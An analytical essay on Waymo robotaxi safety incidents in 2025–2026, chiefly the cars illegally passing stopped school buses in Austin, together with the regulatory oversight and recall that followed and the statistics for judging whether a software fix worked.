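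### Safe on average, or in every clear situation?

The DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways because they kept doing something that a careful driver wouldn't do. The ban is hard to explain by average harm, since the incidents hurt nobody and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

Supporters of an average standard want to release software once it causes less harm than human drivers. They argue that any further delay would allow injuries the software could have prevented, and that requiring good behaviour in every situation could keep a life-saving system off the road because of one weakness. Koopman has argued that a better average isn't enough. Years of good driving don't excuse a human driver who carelessly injures someone, and Koopman would hold the software to a similar duty of care.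 An average standard also allows harm to shift from one group to another. For example, a fleet could meet the standard by cutting total injuries from 100 to 20, even if injuries to road workers rose from two to four.

To apply Koopman's standard, someone has to say which situations are clear and what a careful driver would do in them. That is easy for a row of cones, but it was harder for a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026.

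A driverless Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off, within two blocks of an elementary school. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The child had minor injuries. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Admits One of Their Robotaxi's Hit a Child in California* reports Waymo's claim that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph.

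By an average standard, this favours the car, because one minor injury barely changes Waymo's record and, if the model is right, a person would have done worse. But the comparison starts when the child appears, and apparently assumes the human approached at the same speed as the car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a federal investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough before the child appeared. It lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

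A small difference in approach speed would have mattered a great deal. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. A car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could therefore have stopped completely in that distance from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

The modelled human driver would have had to approach more slowly to stop in time, because people react later. Waymo's figures imply that this driver would have begun braking about a quarter of a second after the car did, assuming braking at 8 metres per second squared and a response time of 0.2 seconds for the car. The driver could then have stopped in time from about 13 mph. These estimates are rough and assume the child would have appeared at the same distance from a slower car.

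So the outcome with a careful human driver depends on whether that person would have been going 17 mph or 13 mph past double-parked cars at school drop-off. Waymo's comparison doesn't establish which, and careful people may disagree about it. Developers could ask raters to choose a speed for scenes like this before telling them whether a child runs out, and base a requirement on their answers. Investigations by NHTSA and the NTSB were still open in November 2026.

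### Who checks before release

In the United States, no federal agency approves driving software before a company releases it. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA conducts investigations and oversees recalls afterwards. It began investigating Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin.

States can require more. In California, a company needs DMV approval for its operational design domain, and the state's utilities commission (CPUC) reviews how it will protect passengers. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger plan on 14 August, covering a larger area and a new vehicle that the DMV had already approved. According to Sierra Daily News, DMV rules from April 2026 add stricter criteria for safety readiness and require more data reporting. Even so, the state did not learn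 that the June fix for construction zones had failed until cars drove into the zones again.

Under the UN and EU rules, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties its criteria to the system's operational design domain. The review also finds it unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics. The UN's vehicle forum planned to adopt a wider regulation for automated driving in June 2026, to take effect in 2027.

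Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The government will authorise vehicles before they drive themselves and can later suspend or withdraw that authorisation. Under the timetable it announced in 2025, permits for pilot services start in spring 2026 and the full scheme starts in the second half of 2027.

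## Robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo released driving software on 20 August 2025 that no federal agency had to approve, and it reached most of the company's driverless fleet by mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that was letting children off. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its stop arm and crossing control arm were out. The crossing control arm is a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper. The car stopped, then edged right to avoid the front of the bus, turned left in front of it near the children, and drove past the stop arm on the other side.

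NHTSA learned of the incident from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency noted in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The news from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its school bus recordings. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software picks out possible violations, the camera company's staff filter them, and the district's police decide which ones to cite, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. An assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school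 buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had alerted the district to the Waymo cars. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week.

### Waymo's explanation

Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and as a result the software in some cars determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. A car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would then move off to clear the way while the bus's signals were still active.

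An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a car moves out of the way when it estimates a chance above 0.5 that a bus is about to pull out. For a bus that is still loading, the old prediction method estimates 0.2 and the car waits, while the new method estimates 0.6 and the car goes. The new method might still be more accurate for traffic as a whole, and engineers who tested only how well it predicted movement could have approved it.

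Waymo's fix reversed two of the car's priorities, so that staying stopped for a school bus was supposed to come before clearing the way. The same update included "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo didn't describe.

The case is evidence about how learned behaviour can go wrong after an update, and about human advice to a driverless car. No public document shows how Waymo trained the changed prediction method, or what human feedback it used, if any, so the case isn't evidence for or against demonstrations, comparisons or any other particular kind of feedback.

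### The fix and what followed

Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with extended stop arms. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) told Waymo that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. In 2026, however, it did restrict freeway driving while it looked for the causes of its construction-zone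 failures.

Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the cameras had filmed all 19 violations by 14 November, three days before the last cars received the hotfix.

That can't explain the violations after 17 November. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Nine days later Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles, which required no more work because every car already had the hotfix. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*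 (2025) that the updates had brought performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". The Independent reports another violation on 19 December, and the NTSB is investigating others on 12 and 14 January. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

### Seven buses and four hours

In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. For four hours, district staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations happened afterwards.

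Waymo later described this as collecting data on various light patterns and conditions. It could have provided good examples of how different lamps flash and how stop arms look from different angles. At ten frames a second, two cars recording for four hours would produce 288,000 frames, but they would show only seven buses. A parking lot also lacks most of what makes the task hard on a street, such as other traffic driving past the bus. If the remaining failures came from how the car decides when to start moving, recordings of lamps would do little to fix them.

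Neither the district nor Waymo has said whether Waymo trained on the recordings or when any resulting software reached the cars. The cars involved in later violations may therefore have been running software not yet trained on the recordings.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and a turn lane, but no divider, so traffic on both sides had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

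The NTSB used video to reconstruct what happened next. Three vehicles went past the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its question to remote assistance, and another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane next to it. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them crashed.

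The NTSB has not determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. The agent may have had a poor view of the lamps or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off.

This incident doesn't fit the explanation in the recall report. The Waymo car was on the other side of the road, so it wasn't in the bus's way, and the query it sent was about the signals. The driving software had correctly stopped the car, which was better than what it did after following the advice it received.

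A single answer can be too little evidence for moving off, even if remote assistants are usually right. Suppose the car's sensors put the chance that the signals are active at 90 per cent, and a remote assistant answers such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. The chance that the signals are still active after a "No" is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

With these invented figures, a car that follows the advice still has about a one-in-six chance of passing an active bus. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce this to 0.4 per cent, but only if the two assistants' mistakes were independent. Waiting for the bus to leave would usually delay the car by less than a minute.

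In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman suggests, as one option, treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. The car would then only have to recognise the bus. It would also need some way to get past a bus that has parked for the day, and that exception could fail too. Another option is to avoid scheduled bus stops when buses use them, since school districts publish the locations and times.

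### Comparing the explanation with the evidence

Koopman also argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos. In many of them, the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, so it never "proceeded again". He adds that a loading bus won't move until its signals are off, so getting out of its way achieves nothing.

Reporters who reviewed the videos also saw several kinds of failure. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes cars that didn't stop, cars that stopped beside the bus after passing its first stop arm, and cars that stopped briefly and then drove around it. In a December video described in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025), the car stopped only after committing the violation.

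| What the car did | Does Waymo's recall explanation cover it? |
|---|---|
| Stopped or slowed, then moved off while the signals were active | Yes |
| Passed the first stop arm, stopped beside the bus, then went on | Only the second part |
| Passed without visibly slowing | Probably not |
| Stopped, asked a remote assistant and followed a wrong answer | No |

The explanation might cover slightly more cases than Koopman allows. Waymo's wording includes cars that were "stopping" for a bus, and the first event it attributes to the fault was a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour on 22 September and then continued. If the software decided very early that it was blocking the bus, the car might hardly slow at all. But an early decision wouldn't explain why a car drives past the first arm and then stops. Late recognition of the signals seems a better explanation, and Waymo's interest in light patterns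 suggests it was considering something similar.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. The district had found 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven aren't among Waymo's 12. Waymo may have attributed them to other causes, or may not have matched every citation to a recording when it filed.

FOX 7 Austin dates the district's videos from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November. The August release did not yet exist on 19 August and reached most cars only in mid-September, so it is unlikely to have caused any violations filmed in August. But 19 August may only be when the district started looking, and all 19 violations could have happened after mid-September, at a rate of about 2.2 a week rather than 1.5. A list of the violations' dates would show whether any happened before then.

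Waymo's account therefore probably explains some of the incidents, but not all of them. Koopman speculates that a move towards end-to-end learning made the behaviour harder to correct, but nothing Waymo has published confirms this.

### Better than human drivers?

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give the figures. Koopman made his own comparison. He estimates that Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, and they committed 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. Human drivers committed more than 7,000 in an area with roughly 700,000 residents and about two cars per household. He estimates that about 1 per cent of drivers were caught.

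The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and 2,000 cars come to 1,000 miles per car per week, while a typical American car covers a little over 200. Per mile, the gap shrinks from about twelve times to between two and three times. That would still contradict Waymo's claim, but the estimate is rough and assumes that both groups drive equally often where and when school buses stop. Most of the 24 violations also happened before the fix.

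Koopman also points out that about 98 per cent of the people cited didn't get a second citation that semester. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so a citation for one car prevents the next violation only if the developer fixes the fault in all of them.

A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met one, and what criteria allowed the car or a remote assistant to decide to pass it. The violation rate could vary greatly depending on the number of encounters. If the 200 Austin cars drove 200,000 miles a week and met a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles, 1.5 violations a week would mean they passed 7.5 per cent of the buses. If they met one every 1,000 miles, the figure would be 0.75 per cent.

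### Checking whether the fix worked

The district's average allows a simple test of the fix. If violations occur independently at 1.5 a week, the chance of none in four weeks is

e^(−1.5 × 4) = e^(−6) ≈ 0.0025

or 0.25 per cent. Four clear weeks would therefore be strong evidence that something had changed, but they wouldn't show that the problem had gone. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 3/4, or 0.75 a week, which is half the old one. Showing that the rate was below one violation per 36-week school year would take 108 clear school weeks, or three years.

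Austin did not have four weeks without a violation immediately after the fix. From 17 November to mid-January, no gap between violations lasted longer than 24 days. The school district counted five more violations in that time, which included about 5.3 weeks of school, assuming three weeks of holidays. The old rate would have produced eight on average, and half that rate would have produced four. Even at the old rate, there was a 19 per cent chance of five or fewer. Five violations are too few to show whether the fix helped, but they do show that it didn't make the cars reliably obey the law.

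A clear month can be less convincing than the calculation suggests. If two of the four weeks are school holidays, the chance of a clear month with no improvement rises from 0.25 to 5 per cent. Halving the number of cars on the road has the same effect. A growing fleet makes a clear month more convincing, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that Waymo expanded its Austin service area to 140 square miles.

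Clustering also makes months without violations more common than the formula predicts. For example, one awkward bus stop on a busy robotaxi route could produce several violations in a week, then none after the route changes.

The count also depends on the cameras and on the people who review the recordings. Between 18 and 20 November, the district learned of three more violations, which its cameras had filmed by 14 November. The most recent week can therefore appear to have no violations because nobody has finished reviewing the recordings, and a city without cameras on its buses may not count any violations at all.

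### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

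The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. Waymo finished installing the fix about 13 weeks into the school year, and roughly 35 more school weeks passed before NHTSA opened the query. Even if the weekly rate had fallen by 60 per cent, slightly more than half of all incidents would have come after the fix. Waymo's total mileage also grew greatly over that time, so the rate per mile could have fallen further.

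Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because the total number of incidents is confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin but withholds the total. The public figures from Austin also show the opposite pattern, with 19 violations before the fix was complete and five in the next two months. NHTSA must either know about many later incidents that the district's published totals don't include, or have left some of the early ones out of its count.

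Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The last publicly known incident in Austin was on 25 March, when a Waymo car passed a bus as children were boarding.

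If Waymo's claim is correct, it is good evidence of improvement. School was in session for roughly 20 weeks between April and early November. At the old rate, Austin alone would have had about 30 violations in that time, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a trillion. The upper bound on the new rate is 3/20, or 0.15 violations a week, which is a tenth of the old rate. At that rate there would still be about five violations per school year.

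However, a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, and the calculation is valid only if the district kept reviewing recordings and issuing citations as before. The claim and NHTSA's finding could both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. In that case, the November fix would have been inadequate, and most of the improvement would have come from a later change that Waymo has not identified. NHTSA was still investigating in late November 2026.

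### A failure a thousand times rarer

The Austin district could test the fix only because the violations were common. A failure a thousand times rarer would occur 0.0015 times a week, or about once in 18 school years. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would then be a 99.4 per cent chance of four weeks without a failure, and a 97 per cent chance of the 20 weeks without one implied by Waymo's claim.

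The record would need 4,000 clear weeks, or 111 school years, to be as convincing as four clear weeks are at the old rate. Ten cities with as many robotaxis and bus cameras as Austin could collect that many weeks in 11 school years, if the software stayed the same.
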